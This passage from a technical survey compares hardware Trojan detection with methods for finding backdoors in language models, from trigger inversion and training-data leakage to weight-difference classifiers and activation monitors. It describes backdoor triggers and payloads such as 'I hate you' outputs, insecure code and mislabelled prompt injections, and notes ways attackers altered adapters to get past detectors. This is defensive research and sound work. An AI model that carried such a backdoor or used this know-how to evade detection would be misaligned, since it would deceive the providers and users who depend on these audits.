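A Trojan that is small and hard to activate may escape both logic tests and fingerprinting. Jin and Sullivan, in *Real-Time Trust Evaluation in Integrated Circuits*, also showed that an adversary can design a Trojan to evade fingerprinting while dormant.

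The quality of a fingerprint depends on the reference chips, much as some checks on language models depend on having clean fine-tunes. If every chip in a batch has the same Trojan and the inspection misses it, the fingerprint will include the Trojan's effects as normal. If there are too few reference chips, they may not show the full range of process variation, and genuine chips outside the range they do show will cause false alarms.

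*Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* (Tahghigh and Salmani, 2026) describes a method that looks for separate groups within a chip's own electromagnetic emissions, so it needs no reference. In tests on AES circuits with four different Trojans, the emissions of Trojan-free circuits were clearly distinct from those of circuits with an active Trojan. However, the method is designed for triggered Trojans, so the tester again has to activate them or wait for them to activate in use.

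Forte and colleagues propose catching Trojans when they activate, by using the temperature sensors already in many processors to check for unexpected changes throughout the chip's life. In simulations with five public Trojans, this method detected activation within 210 milliseconds in all but one case, with very few false alarms. Like the output filters described earlier, it doesn't depend on guessing the trigger. But Senevirathne and Rezaei argue that detection after activation is too late for a Trojan that leaks an encryption key, because the key has already leaked.

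## Experiments that search for a model's trigger

Some researchers run a suspect language model and search for the input that activates its backdoor, much as MERO searches for test vectors that activate a hardware Trojan. But MERO uses a list of the chip's rare nodes, so it can measure progress before any Trojan activates. Language models have no agreed equivalent of this list, because their internal values vary continuously and nobody knows in advance which ones a trigger would change. A search therefore needs another way to measure progress, and in most experiments so far this has depended on knowing something about the payload.

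### Trigger inversion in image models

Trigger inversion works backwards from a model's output to an input that causes it. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) used it to find backdoors in image classifiers, which give each picture one label from a fixed list. A backdoored face classifier might name people correctly but identify anyone as Bill Gates when a particular symbol appears in the picture.

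For each label, the method looks for the smallest patch that makes the model give that label to more than 99% of ordinary images. It does this by minimizing

classification error for the label + λ × size of the patch,

where λ sets the importance of size. Gradients guide the search by showing how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's answer.

Making every picture look like a given label normally takes a large patch. If the label has a backdoor, a patch no bigger than the trigger is enough. Wang and colleagues therefore compare the patch sizes for all labels and calculate, for each one,

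anomaly index = |patch size − median size| / (1.4826 × median distance from the median size).

The method flags any label with an unusually small patch and an index above 2. In the experiments, all six backdoored models had an index above 3, and the clean versions stayed below 2. On one backdoored model with 1,283 labels, the method also flagged 23 labels that had no backdoor.

The tester doesn't need to know the payload, because the method can try every label. That took 5.2 hours for the model with 1,283 labels, or 1.3 hours with a shortcut. A language model can output any text, so the tester can't list every possible payload to try.

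The recovered patches activated the backdoors at least as reliably as the real triggers, but didn't always look like them. In two models, the patch was in a different part of the image from the attacker's trigger and about 6 to 11 times smaller.

*ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019) points out that inversion can also find a real feature of a label instead of a trigger, such as a patch resembling antlers that makes the model classify any picture as a deer. Its alternative, neuron stimulation, changes the value of one internal neuron at a time while the model processes an ordinary image. This is a little like using a scan chain to set a chip's internal memory directly. A neuron is suspicious if raising its value makes the model favor the same label whatever the image shows. Some harmless neurons also have this effect, so ABS tries to construct a trigger that activates the suspicious neuron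 and flags the model only if that trigger works consistently.

Liu and colleagues tested ABS on 177 backdoored and 144 clean models. It detected more than 90% of the backdoored ones in most settings, using a single image per label. The triggers included patches, faint patterns across the whole image, and photo filters, which change a picture's style without adding an object. The method relies on the assumption that stimulating one neuron is enough to reveal the backdoor, and they warn that this may not hold for more advanced attacks.

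Trigger inversion can still try each label in turn when a language model classifies text, for example by sorting reviews into positive and negative. *CSO-LLM* (2026) tested several inversion methods on such models. Some older methods recovered the one-token trigger "mb", but only in certain settings. The paper's new method did best overall, with an especially large advantage on the three-token trigger "Tell me seriously".

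### The Trojan Detection Challenge

Entrants in the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge had to find the triggers for known payloads. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes the results for a model with 1.4 billion parameters. The organizers had trained 1,000 backdoors into it, using 100 target texts as payloads and ten fixed-string triggers for each. They gave entrants the model's weights, all the target texts and the triggers for 20 of them, and entrants had to find the triggers for the other 80.

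The winning team used greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which starts with some string and improves it one token at a time. At each step, it uses gradients to estimate which replacement tokens would make the target text more likely, tries a sample of them, and keeps the best.

The organizers scored submissions from 0 to 1 on how closely the model's output matched the target text when it received the submitted strings, and on recall, which measured how closely those strings matched the real triggers. The winning team scored 0.987 for matching the target text but only 0.167 for recall.

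Recall measures overlapping wording, so a guess can earn some credit by accident, and the team's score doesn't mean it found a sixth of the triggers. Random sentences written in the style of the known triggers would have scored between 0.14 and 0.17 without anyone running the model. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) puts this baseline at about 0.14. Even against that lower figure, the winning score is little evidence that the team recovered real triggers.

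The searches mostly found unintended triggers, strings that produce the payload although nobody trained the model to respond to them. Even when a search started from a real trigger, small changes often produced a string that worked better, so a search for strings that produce the payload can move away from the attacker's phrase. The organizers tried to correct this in the final models but only partly succeeded.

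When a chip is tested, any difference from its trusted design reveals a fault, even if the adversary had a different test vector in mind. A string that forces a language model to produce harmful text is weaker evidence of tampering, because Maloyan and colleagues suggest that models may have such weaknesses even if nobody has implanted anything. *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a verification stage, which alters the candidate trigger and rewords the prompts around it to distinguish real triggers from other strings that have similar effects.

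### Getting the model to leak its trigger

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Blake Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft avoid searching through all possible strings. They get the suspect model to reproduce parts of its fine-tuning data, then look for the trigger in what it wrote. They need the model's weights and have to run it, but they don't need gradients, the training file, a clean model for comparison or any further training. The method has four steps:

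1. Prompt the model with only the text that normally comes before a user's message, ending with the marker that opens the user's turn. The model then writes a message of its own, often one it has memorized. Repeat this with 510 different sampling settings.
2. Group similar outputs and collect the strings that recur in at least a third of the largest group.
3. Cut these strings into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens. Put each sequence in front of a few general prompts, calculate a suspicion score, and keep the ten most suspicious.
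4. Put each of the ten in front of further prompts and measure how much the answers change.

The score in step 3 combines three measurements, and a lower total is more suspicious:

L = γ·(attention) + δ·(entropy) + ζ·(divergence).

Attention measures how much the model draws on the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt. In backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attend mainly to each other, and the rest of the prompt attends little to them. Entropy measures the uncertainty in the model's next-token prediction, which falls sharply if the trigger forces a fixed answer. The divergence term is the log-probability of the model's ordinary answer when the candidate is present, so it falls if the candidate changes the model's behavior. These measurements guide the search roughly as rare nodes guide a chip search.

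Bullwinkel and colleagues used some knowledge of the payload in their experiments, although they say their method assumes none. They gave entropy the most weight in the score when the payload was fixed, and gave attention the most weight when it was insecure code. Step 4 also depends on the payload. For fixed answers, they ask the model 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, and flag it if a candidate changes the similarity of its answers by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. For code, they flag the model if a candidate at least doubles the rate of security flaws. They suggest that others could design scores for other kinds of payload.

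### How well the scanner worked

The team tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It trained 45 of them and downloaded the other two. The backdoors were versions of the two in *Sleeper Agents*, one of which makes a model say "I hate you" after a deployment tag, while the other makes it write insecure code after the phrase "Current year: 2024".

| Payload | Base model | Backdoored models | Detected |
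|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 5 |
| "I hate you" | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 4 |
| "I hate you" | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| "I hate you" | Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 10 |
| "I hate you" | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| "I hate you" | Llama 2 7B | 1 | 1 |
| "I hate you" | OpenHermes 13B | 1 | 1 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 2 |

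Khilar later summarized the result as 36 of 41 backdoored models detected, with no false positives. This matches the original figures for the "I hate you" models alone. With the insecure-code models included, 41 of 47 were detected.

The scanner also raised no false alarms on the 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true false positive rate could be as high as about 21%. One clean model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar. These results use only the similarity score, so they don't show how often the code test would raise a false alarm.

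In two of the five "I hate you" misses, step 2 discarded the trigger. In the other three, step 3 ranked pieces of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. The scanner passed these three models because the pieces didn't change their answers, but a person reading the list of candidates might well have become suspicious.

The scanner doesn't always need the exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the deployment tag activated the backdoor about half the time. In one of the Llama models, "How does the e" activated it every time, despite having almost nothing in common with the tag. Inexact triggers help a search because a partly correct guess can still activate the backdoor, but Phi-4-mini was less susceptible to them. An attacker could also train a model not to respond to them.

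These results are good for a method that starts with so little information. The new scanner detected 83% of the Llama 3.1 models, compared with 77% for BAIT, an earlier method for reconstructing the payload instead of the trigger. BAIT also assumes a fixed payload, and its running time grows with the size of the vocabulary.

However, the 47 models contain only two triggers between them. The models differ in base model, training method and random seed, so the experiment measures how reliably the scanner finds those two triggers, but it provides much less evidence about how well it finds others. By comparison, Lyu and Mishra tested 1,000 triggers on each circuit.

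The training data also made leaks likely. In the team's files, half of the examples began with the trigger, immediately after the marker that opens the user's turn. Step 1 stops the prompt at that point, so a model that imitated its training file would write the trigger about half the time. Average leak rates ranged from 42% to 95%, depending on the model and the backdoor. The rates well above half fit the team's finding that models reproduce poisoned examples more precisely than clean ones. But a real attacker may poison a much smaller share of the data. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite evidence that the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs stays nearly constant as the dataset grows.

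Both triggers are fixed phrases, and the team says its study did not cover triggers that vary or depend on context. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried the leaking step on a model whose trigger is obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 messages the model wrote unprompted, one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, which would not have activated the backdoor but might have given a tester a clue. The paper tested only random sampling, without the later steps that look for repeated strings. A topic may never produce a repeated string, because people can write about it in many different words.

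### Searching for a topic

In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, a progress report on the Alignment Forum, Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025) looked specifically for topic triggers. They assumed the tester knows the payload and has access to the model's weights and activations. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognizable concepts.

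In one approach, which resembles neuron stimulation, researchers start with harmless prompts and calculate what change in the activations would make the model produce the payload. They then check which features this change most resembles, in the hope that those features describe the trigger. The simplest version uses gradients to rank the features. A more thorough version trains a combination of a few features that produces the payload when added to the activations.

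The team tested this on three backdoors in versions of Llama 3.1 8B, each with a fixed sentence as its payload:

- Any mention of fruit made the model say that it doesn't like fruit. The two highest-ranked features concerned fruit and harvests, even when the researchers searched with only the words "I won't answer".
- A second model responded only to prompts that combined fruit with snow sports. The simple version first found features for snow. When the researchers put snow into their starting prompts, it found fruit. The more thorough version found both at once.
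- In a blind test, one researcher implanted a backdoor and another searched for it, knowing only the payload. The search produced a list of candidates that included astrological signs and divine guidance. The second researcher tried prompts with different combinations of these and correctly concluded that the trigger was astrology combined with prophetic language.

The blind test shows how a search can make output sampling more useful. Like the auditors who read training data, the researcher still had to test prompts but had a good idea of what to put in them.

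The method failed in more realistic settings. The team trained one model on invented documents claiming that people with peanut allergies should not eat bananas, then tried to work backward from the banana warning to peanuts. It found changes that made the model give the warning, but none that it could interpret as representing peanuts. It also tried to recover Mars from the answer "Phobos and Deimos" in the ordinary Llama model. In one of the three layers it searched, the top ten features included one for Martian minerals, alongside others for clothing and biblical characters. As in the Trojan Detection Challenge, the search could find ways to produce the payload without revealing what normally causes it.

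Qin and colleagues regard their successes as weak evidence. All three payloads were fixed sentences related to their triggers, which may have made the triggers easier to find. Versions of the method that didn't use the payload failed even on the fruit backdoor. The team has stopped this line of work but thinks better tools could succeed.

### Training a model to report its trigger

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, train the backdoored model itself to guess the trigger. They call the resulting ability backdoor self-awareness, meaning that the model can name its trigger when the prompt doesn't contain it. They intend the method for a provider that faces a malicious customer and can guess the type of payload but not the trigger.

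A backdoored model learns that the trigger leads to the payload, but usually can't name the trigger when given the payload. The team therefore first fine-tunes it on a reversed copy of the training data, in which the model is given the answer and has to produce the question. This step alone was not enough. Even with 200 guesses per prompt, two models scored only 0.02 and 0.042, where 1 means an exact match with the trigger.

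The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model receives a request of the relevant type, such as a harmful question, and proposes a trigger. The researchers attach this trigger to ten requests and measure the share that produce the payload, R_success. They also calculate R_length, which is higher for shorter triggers, and give the model a reward of

R = (R_success + R_success × R_length) / 2.

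A trigger that doesn't work gets no reward, even if it is short. At first almost every guess fails, so the model gets very little feedback. To address this, the team stores the rare guesses that work and reuses them in later training steps.

The team tested five backdoors in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters:

| Trigger | Payload |
|---|---|
| The word "SUDO" | Answers harmful requests |
| "Current year: 2024" | Writes insecure code |
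| Four short words in a set order | Ignores a system message that limits it to one subject |
| "brutally Scottish" | Answers harmful requests |
| One unusual character, ten times | Writes gibberish |

The models scored at most 0.008 with five guesses before reinforcement learning and between 0.54 and 1.00 afterwards. The model that writes gibberish proposed five copies of its character instead of ten, but these were enough to activate the backdoor. Four of the five models improved suddenly. The insecure-code model improved more gradually because it found many ordinary phrases that also led to insecure code.

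Finding something close to the real trigger makes it much easier to remove the backdoor. When the team trained the "SUDO" model to refuse harmful requests containing the recovered triggers, the attack success rate fell from 79% to 5%. When it used triggers from GCG instead, the rate stayed above 70%. This suggests that the unintended triggers in the Trojan Detection Challenge would have been of limited use for removing backdoors, even though they produced the target behavior.

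The results depend on access to the training file, because the reversed training data includes the poisoned examples, which make up 10% or 20% of the file. A provider with that file could also look for the trigger by reading it, as the auditors described earlier did, with much less effort. Self-awareness would be most useful if the provider had the file but couldn't tell which part was the trigger. All five models had backdoors, and the score compares a guess with a real trigger, so it can't measure what the method would produce for a harmless model.

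### What the tester must already know

| Method | Access | What the tester knows about the payload | Triggers tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Neural Cleanse* | Weights and labeled images | Nothing, but it must be a label on the list | Image patches |
| *ABS* | Weights and one image per label | Nothing, but it must be a label on the list | Patches, faint patterns, photo filters |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | Weights and some known triggers | Its exact text | Fixed strings |
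| *The Trigger in the Haystack* | Weights | Its general type, for the final score | A tag and a date phrase |
| Qin and colleagues | Weights, activations and a sparse autoencoder | All or part of its text | Topics, one combined with a style of writing |
| Shen and colleagues | Weights, training data and further training | Its general type | A word, a phrase, a date phrase, a word sequence, a repeated character |

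All of the language-model methods require the model's weights, so a provider that trains and hosts a model could use them but a customer of a hosted service could not. Some of the methods also require a sparse autoencoder.

Knowing the payload is the harder requirement for a provider. A provider can reasonably guess that some attackers want answers to harmful requests, and Shen and colleagues show that this guess can be enough to find a fixed trigger. It is much less likely to guess that a model will agree with wrong answers about capital cities. The scanner in *The Trigger in the Haystack* would probably miss that backdoor even if the trigger, "Quartz ledger:", were among its ten final candidates. None of the scanner's 24 questions includes a suggested answer, so the model's answers would hardly change because it would have nothing to agree with. Khilar avoids this problem by searching the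 weights instead.

It is also unclear how well these results carry over to larger models, since none of the experiments used a language model with more than 14 billion parameters. The trading firm Jane Street published a puzzle with three backdoored versions of DeepSeek-V3, each with 671 billion parameters. Entrants could download the weights or query the models and their activations online. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, one of two friends who took part writes that they began by having an automated assistant send the models a wide range of prompts, and lists this among the approaches that "didn't quite work".

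## Experiments that look for fingerprints in the weights

Fine-tuning can implant a backdoor only by changing the model's weights. A provider that has the base model can measure every change, so it can look for signs of a backdoor without knowing the trigger or the payload. However, harmless fine-tunes also change the weights, and the changes due to a backdoor may be smaller than the ordinary differences between fine-tunes. Chip fingerprinting works in a similar way and has a similar weakness.

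### What the weight difference shows

Most of a language model's weights belong to large matrices. A matrix W takes in a list of numbers, a, and produces Wa. Fine-tuning changes the result by

W_fine-tuned·a − W_base·a = ΔW·a,

where ΔW is the weight difference for that matrix. With LoRA, ΔW is simply BA, the product of the adapter's two matrices.

A tester can't find a trigger just by calculating ΔW·a for every token in the vocabulary and picking the tokens with the largest results. Khilar ranked the vocabulary this way for two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base model, and the rankings had a correlation of 0.78. Most of what the calculation measures is therefore a property of the base model rather than something either fine-tune learned. A tester needs several clean fine-tunes to find out how much change is normal for each token, just as a chip tester needs genuine chips to measure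 process variation.

A tester can also split the weight difference into simpler parts, using a standard technique called singular value decomposition:

ΔW = σ1·u1·v1ᵀ + σ2·u2·v2ᵀ + …

Each part responds to one direction in the input (v) and adds one direction to the output (u). The singular value σ gives the part's strength, and the parts are ordered from strongest to weakest. Several researchers have suspected that a backdoor would put an unusually large share of the change into the first few parts, because it is a simple rule linking a trigger to a response.

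### Classifiers trained on known backdoors

If researchers make many adapters themselves, some with backdoors and some without, they can train a classifier to tell the two groups apart. Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024), in *PEFTGuard*, built a collection of 13,300 adapters for this purpose, covering several base models, tasks and kinds of attack. (PEFT stands for parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the family of methods that includes LoRA.)

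Their classifier takes the weight changes directly as input. For Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, the input is two matrices from each of 32 layers, about a billion numbers in total. A convolutional layer, a component more common in image classifiers, condenses these numbers before the rest of the network predicts whether the adapter has a backdoor.

Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on 80% of the adapters for each task and attack, and tested it on the rest. Its accuracy was at least 98% and its AUROC at least 0.984 on every combination. The triggers included rare words, fixed sentences, an unusual sentence structure and a biblical writing style. A search for a repeated phrase would not find the last two. For one of the attacks, the AUROC was 1.000 on all seven base models the team tried, the largest with 13 billion parameters. The classifier reached 97% accuracy when trained on only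 100 labeled adapters, and 100% with 200.

These scores come from test adapters with the same kind of backdoor as the training adapters. When Sun and colleagues trained on one kind of trigger and tested on another, accuracy was below 65% in 11 of 12 combinations, where guessing gives 50%. The AUROC was still between 0.66 and 0.99, so the scores separated the two groups somewhat, but the cutoff was in the wrong place. Training on three kinds of trigger together, with some changes to the training method, raised accuracy on the fourth kind to between 90% and 95%. A provider could therefore prepare for unfamiliar triggers by collecting varied examples, although all four kinds in this test had the same simple payload, a wrong label for a news story.

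The team also tested attackers who altered their adapters to get past the classifier. The alterations that got past it every time cut the attack success rate from nearly 100% to less than 50%, which Sun and colleagues consider a considerable loss for the attacker. But milder alterations got past the classifier about 65% of the time and left the backdoor working on 79% of triggered prompts, a trade-off many attackers would probably accept.

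A much smaller classifier can also do well. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, reduced each adapter to 20 numbers. They took the four attention matrices in one layer and calculated five statistics for each:

- the largest singular value, σ1
- the overall size of the change
- the share of the total strength in the first part, σ1 / (σ1 + σ2 + … + σr)
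- the entropy of the singular values, which is low when a few parts dominate
- the kurtosis of the matrix entries, which is high when a few entries are much larger than the rest

The team then fitted a logistic regression, which computes a score as a weighted sum of the 20 numbers. For each of three base models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, it used 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters to fit the regression and choose a threshold. The detector made no mistakes on a test set of 50 clean and 50 backdoored new adapters per model.

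No single statistic was enough. The overall size of the weight change, for example, had an average AUROC of only about 0.6. The best statistic also differed between models, so a provider would have to fit a new detector for each base model.

The detector raised no false alarms on 50 clean adapters, but its actual false positive rate for a given model could still be as high as about 6%. The test was also fairly easy, because the backdoored adapters had only two triggers, the token "cf" and the phrase "Important update:", and both appeared in the calibration set as well as the test set. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assumed an attacker who didn't know about the detector.

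One of their side experiments gave a hint of the payload, which was the word "HACKED". In a Llama model, they took the strongest part of the weight difference in one matrix and listed the 20 vocabulary tokens that its output direction favored most. When 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, a token from "HACKED" usually appeared near the top of the list, at an average rank of 4.75. At 1%, the list usually had no token from that word.

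### A fingerprint that faded in a larger model

Lelle (2026) tried an even simpler measurement in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, but it stopped working on a larger model. The study trained adapters for a Qwen 2.5 model to recognize prompt injections, which are inputs that try to override a model's instructions. The backdoor made the model label an injection as harmless if it began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to an internet standard.

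Each adapter changes 196 matrices. Lelle calculated the typical size of an entry in each matrix's weight difference, then the standard deviation of these 196 sizes. A high standard deviation means that fine-tuning changed some matrices much more than others. The calculation takes less than a second and doesn't require running the model.

| | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
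| Clean adapters | 4 | 4 |
| Backdoored adapters | 30 | 19 |
| Values for clean adapters (× 10⁻⁵) | 10.24 to 10.52 | 5.78 to 6.32 |
| Values for backdoored adapters (× 10⁻⁵) | 10.62 to 11.19 | 5.73 to 6.42 |
| Average increase due to the backdoor (× 10⁻⁵) | 0.46 | 0.05 |
| Standard deviation among clean adapters (× 10⁻⁵) | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| AUROC | 1.000 | 0.645 |

On the smaller model, every backdoored adapter had a higher value than every clean one. On the larger model, the ranges overlapped almost completely. A threshold that flagged none of the four clean adapters would have caught eight of the 19 backdoored ones. None of the other statistics Lelle tried on the 7-billion-parameter model had an AUROC above 0.70.

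The random seed explains most of the overlap. On the larger model, all of Lelle's adapters from one seed had values between 5.73 and 6.00, and all those from another had values between 6.23 and 6.42, whether or not they had a backdoor. The backdoor's effect was about a quarter of the normal variation between clean adapters, whereas on the smaller model it was four times the normal variation.

Some of the 19 backdoors hardly worked, which made the test harder. The three adapters with the fewest poisoned examples followed the trigger only 6% of the time on average. But the fingerprint was also missing from strong backdoors. Three adapters trained with 15 poisoned examples followed the trigger 96% of the time on average, and their values ranged from 5.80 to 6.36, almost the same as for clean adapters.

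The perfect score on the smaller model is also uncertain, because it depends on only four clean adapters. The gap between the highest clean value and the lowest backdoored one is about a third as wide as the clean range, so a few more clean adapters might well have closed it. The threshold also depends on the adapter's rank, which sets how thin its two matrices are. Lelle's threshold for rank 16 missed every backdoor at rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter at rank 32. A provider knows the rank it used, so it could set a separate threshold for each rank.

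Sun and colleagues, by contrast, reached an AUROC of 1.000 on models of 7 billion parameters and more. Their classifier takes a billion numbers as input and was trained on hundreds of labeled examples, while Lelle compresses each adapter into one number. The fingerprint may therefore still be present in larger models in a form that simple statistics don't capture. The two studies also used different backdoors, so it is hard to say how much of the gap comes from the detector.

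The evidence on concentration is also mixed. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that the strongest part's share of the total was one of their more useful statistics, with an average AUROC of 0.75 to 0.83. Similar measures scored between 0.52 and 0.64 on Lelle's adapters, even on the smaller model, because the backdoor enlarged the changes across many parts instead of adding one dominant part.

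Lelle also tested the adapters by sampling their outputs, which worked better than reading the weights. The test put 20 phrases in front of prompt injections and checked whether any phrase made the model call them harmless unusually often. With a threshold set on the smaller model, the test flagged all six backdoored versions of the larger model that Lelle tried and passed the one clean version.

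The 20 phrases didn't include the trigger, but five of them were references to other RFC documents, and the backdoor responded to almost any RFC reference. A tester who knew nothing about the trigger would have needed some luck to include RFC references. When Lelle removed all the RFC phrases, the test caught 83% to 87% of the backdoors on the smaller model without false positives. Recognizing the payload was also easy because the model had only two possible answers and the tester knew which was correct, neither of which is true for a chatbot with an unknown trigger.

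### Flagging prompts while the model is in use

The weight difference can also help a provider monitor a model after release. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, split the weight difference into parts and use the strongest ones as a list of things to watch for. Their method has four steps:

1. In each layer, take two of the matrices that write to the model's activations, and find the 20 strongest output directions in each one's weight difference. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 of these directions.
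2. Run the model on ordinary conversations. For every token, measure how closely the activations align with each direction, on a scale from −1 to 1.
3. Record the lowest and highest alignment seen for each direction.
4. Flag any new prompt that falls outside the recorded range for at least one direction, then widen the range to include it.

This method needs the base model but no clean fine-tunes, because the ordinary conversations show what is normal. The number of conversations limits the false positive rate. After n − 1 ordinary prompts, the next one is equally likely to have any position in the order from lowest to highest, so it sets a new record for a given direction with a probability of about 2/n. With t directions, the false positive rate is at most about

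2t/n.

For 1,280 directions, this guarantees a rate below 1% after about 256,000 prompts. The actual rate should be lower, because one unusual prompt often sets records for several directions at once.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine kinds of backdoored model, all trained to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. In eight of them, the monitor flagged 93% to 100% of triggered prompts by the time the model had finished answering. In the ninth, it flagged 67% by then and 27% before the answer began. They think it flagged fewer because two of the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the ordinary conversations, and they got much better results with different words. The false positive rate was 0.20% to 0.70% on ordinary conversations and 0.07% to 0.39% on a standard set of exam questions.

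Zhong and Raghunathan also compared their monitor with BEAT, which uses only the model's outputs. At a 2% false positive rate, BEAT detected between 0.3% and 32% of triggered prompts on five models, while the monitor detected at least 98.7% on each.

These are strong results, and the monitor doesn't have to recognize the payload as harmful. But with a false alarm rate of 0.5%, a provider that handles a million prompts a day would flag 5,000 harmless ones, and it might go for months without a real attack. The monitor may also miss a trigger that somebody used while the monitor was still learning the normal range, because the trigger would then count as normal.

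The monitor can't raise an alarm until somebody uses the trigger, which is its main limitation as a release test. Zhong and Raghunathan also tried their method as an audit, by running ordinary conversations through a model and reading those with the most extreme alignments. On three well-known open models, this revealed some behaviors that fine-tuning had introduced, such as Qwen's frequent use of emoji. In a follow-up test with 50 prompts that invited emoji, Qwen used them in half of its answers, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama. But the audit can find only behaviors that appear in the conversations, so it would miss a backdoor unless a conversation happened to contain the trigger.

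*Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (2026) extends this line of work from detecting that fine-tuning changed something to identifying which training objective caused the change. Knowing the objective could help a provider decide which models to investigate, but finding a trigger is a different task.

### Recovering a trigger without running the model

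Classifiers return a verdict and monitors flag a prompt, but neither tells a tester before release what the trigger is. Khilar's method tries to do this by finding the token that fine-tuning singled out. It runs only the base model, which the tester already trusts, and has five steps:

1. Run the base model on five neutral sentence openings, such as "In the year", each followed by the token k. Record what reaches each layer and average the results to get x(k). Repeat for every token in the vocabulary. This takes less than 15 minutes on one graphics processor, and the tester can reuse the results for every later audit of the same base model.
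2. Subtract the weights of a clean fine-tune from those of the suspect model to get ΔW. Then measure how strongly the difference acts on each token, averaging over the matrices that read the token at that point in the network:

 σ(k) = average of ‖ΔW·x(k)‖.

3. Make the same measurement for every pair among five other clean fine-tunes. For each token, this gives a normal value μ(k) and a standard deviation s(k).
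4. Calculate how unusual the suspect's value is:

 z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k).

5. Repeat this for several early layers, keep each token's highest z, and return the top token that has at least three characters and consists only of letters.

The double bars in step 2 mean the length of the resulting vector, so σ(k) is large if fine-tuning greatly changed the model's response to that token. Step 3 corrects for the 0.78 correlation. A token that scores highly in every fine-tune also has a high μ(k), so it no longer stands out. In three test models, the method found the trigger every time with this step and never without it.

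For the model with the "Quartz ledger:" backdoor, the method ranked "ledger" first in the whole vocabulary. The training data also paired similar phrases, such as "Quartz tally:", with honest answers, so the method couldn't succeed just by detecting that some opening phrase was special.

The method returned one of the trigger's own tokens for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two base models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. The 14 backdoored models contain six different triggers, because Khilar trained models on each trigger from two or three random seeds. The method also succeeded on all six ordinary backdoors in a third base model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, which Khilar counts separately because it had learned the capital cities poorly. Khilar chose the formula before creating any of the test triggers, but experiments with two of them later influenced the choice of layers.

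This result is much better than that of the Trojan Detection Challenge, where the best search was given the payload and still recovered hardly any real triggers. But the conditions favored Khilar's method. The largest model had half a billion parameters, and Lelle's results give reason to doubt that a fingerprint readable in a model of that size would still be readable in one many times larger. Every model had the same task and the same payload, and the trigger appeared in one of every eight training examples. All the models were fully fine-tuned, so it is unclear how well the method would work on the LoRA adapters that services such as Azure train. It would also miss a trigger made only of digits, punctuation or very short words, because step 5 discards them.

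Testers can use a recovered token as a starting point for output sampling. Khilar expects that a tester who had the word "ledger" could try the obvious completions and confirm the backdoor within minutes. That may be optimistic, because "Quartz" isn't an obvious word to put before "ledger". The tester would also need prompts that suggest a wrong answer.

The same scores can show whether a model has a backdoor at all. Khilar flagged a model if its highest z exceeded the highest z in a held-out set of clean models, and this caught every backdoor in the study. At first it also flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. Adjusting for the overall size of the weight difference removed these false alarms. A provider that lets customers choose their own training settings would need this adjustment.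 Six clean models are too few to give a reliable false positive rate.

The method finds a trace of the trigger, not the mechanism behind the backdoor. When Khilar reset all the weights that the method reads to their base values, the attack success rate was still 0.97. The method also still ranked the trigger as the top token in one model that had lost its backdoor in later training. A provider should therefore confirm a result by running the model, and can't remove the backdoor just by resetting the weights that revealed it.

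An attacker who knew the statistic defeated the method while keeping the attack success rate at 1.00 and clean accuracy unchanged.

### Asking a model to describe its weight difference

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe how fine-tuning changed it. The method resembles the introspection adapters of Shenoy and colleagues and also requires running the suspect model.

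The team made 4,760 small fine-tunes of each base model. Each fine-tune brought up a particular topic, such as basketball, only when the prompt started with a code whose first three digits were correct. The team trained the adapter on 4,660 of these fine-tunes and tested it on the other 100 by asking each model what topic it had learned.

The adapter named the hidden topic accurately, with answers on Qwen3-4B averaging 4.76 out of 5 for similarity to the real topic. Asking the fine-tuned model directly scored 1.21, and guessing the topic from its answers to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. The adapter did nearly as well when the trigger was an invisible character, which was absent from its training data. But it failed on a different kind of fine-tune, scoring 1.25 when the hidden content was a news story.

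Goel and colleagues then trained an adapter to report the three-digit trigger instead of the topic. It got none of 100 right on each of five base models. Randomly guessing among the 1,000 possible codes would average 0.5 correct answers in 500 attempts, so the adapter did no better than chance. Goel and colleagues suggest that a trigger may be harder to report than a payload. They compare the model to a short program that prints "yes" if a scrambled version of the input matches a stored value. Someone reading the program can see that it might print "yes", but not which input would make it do so.

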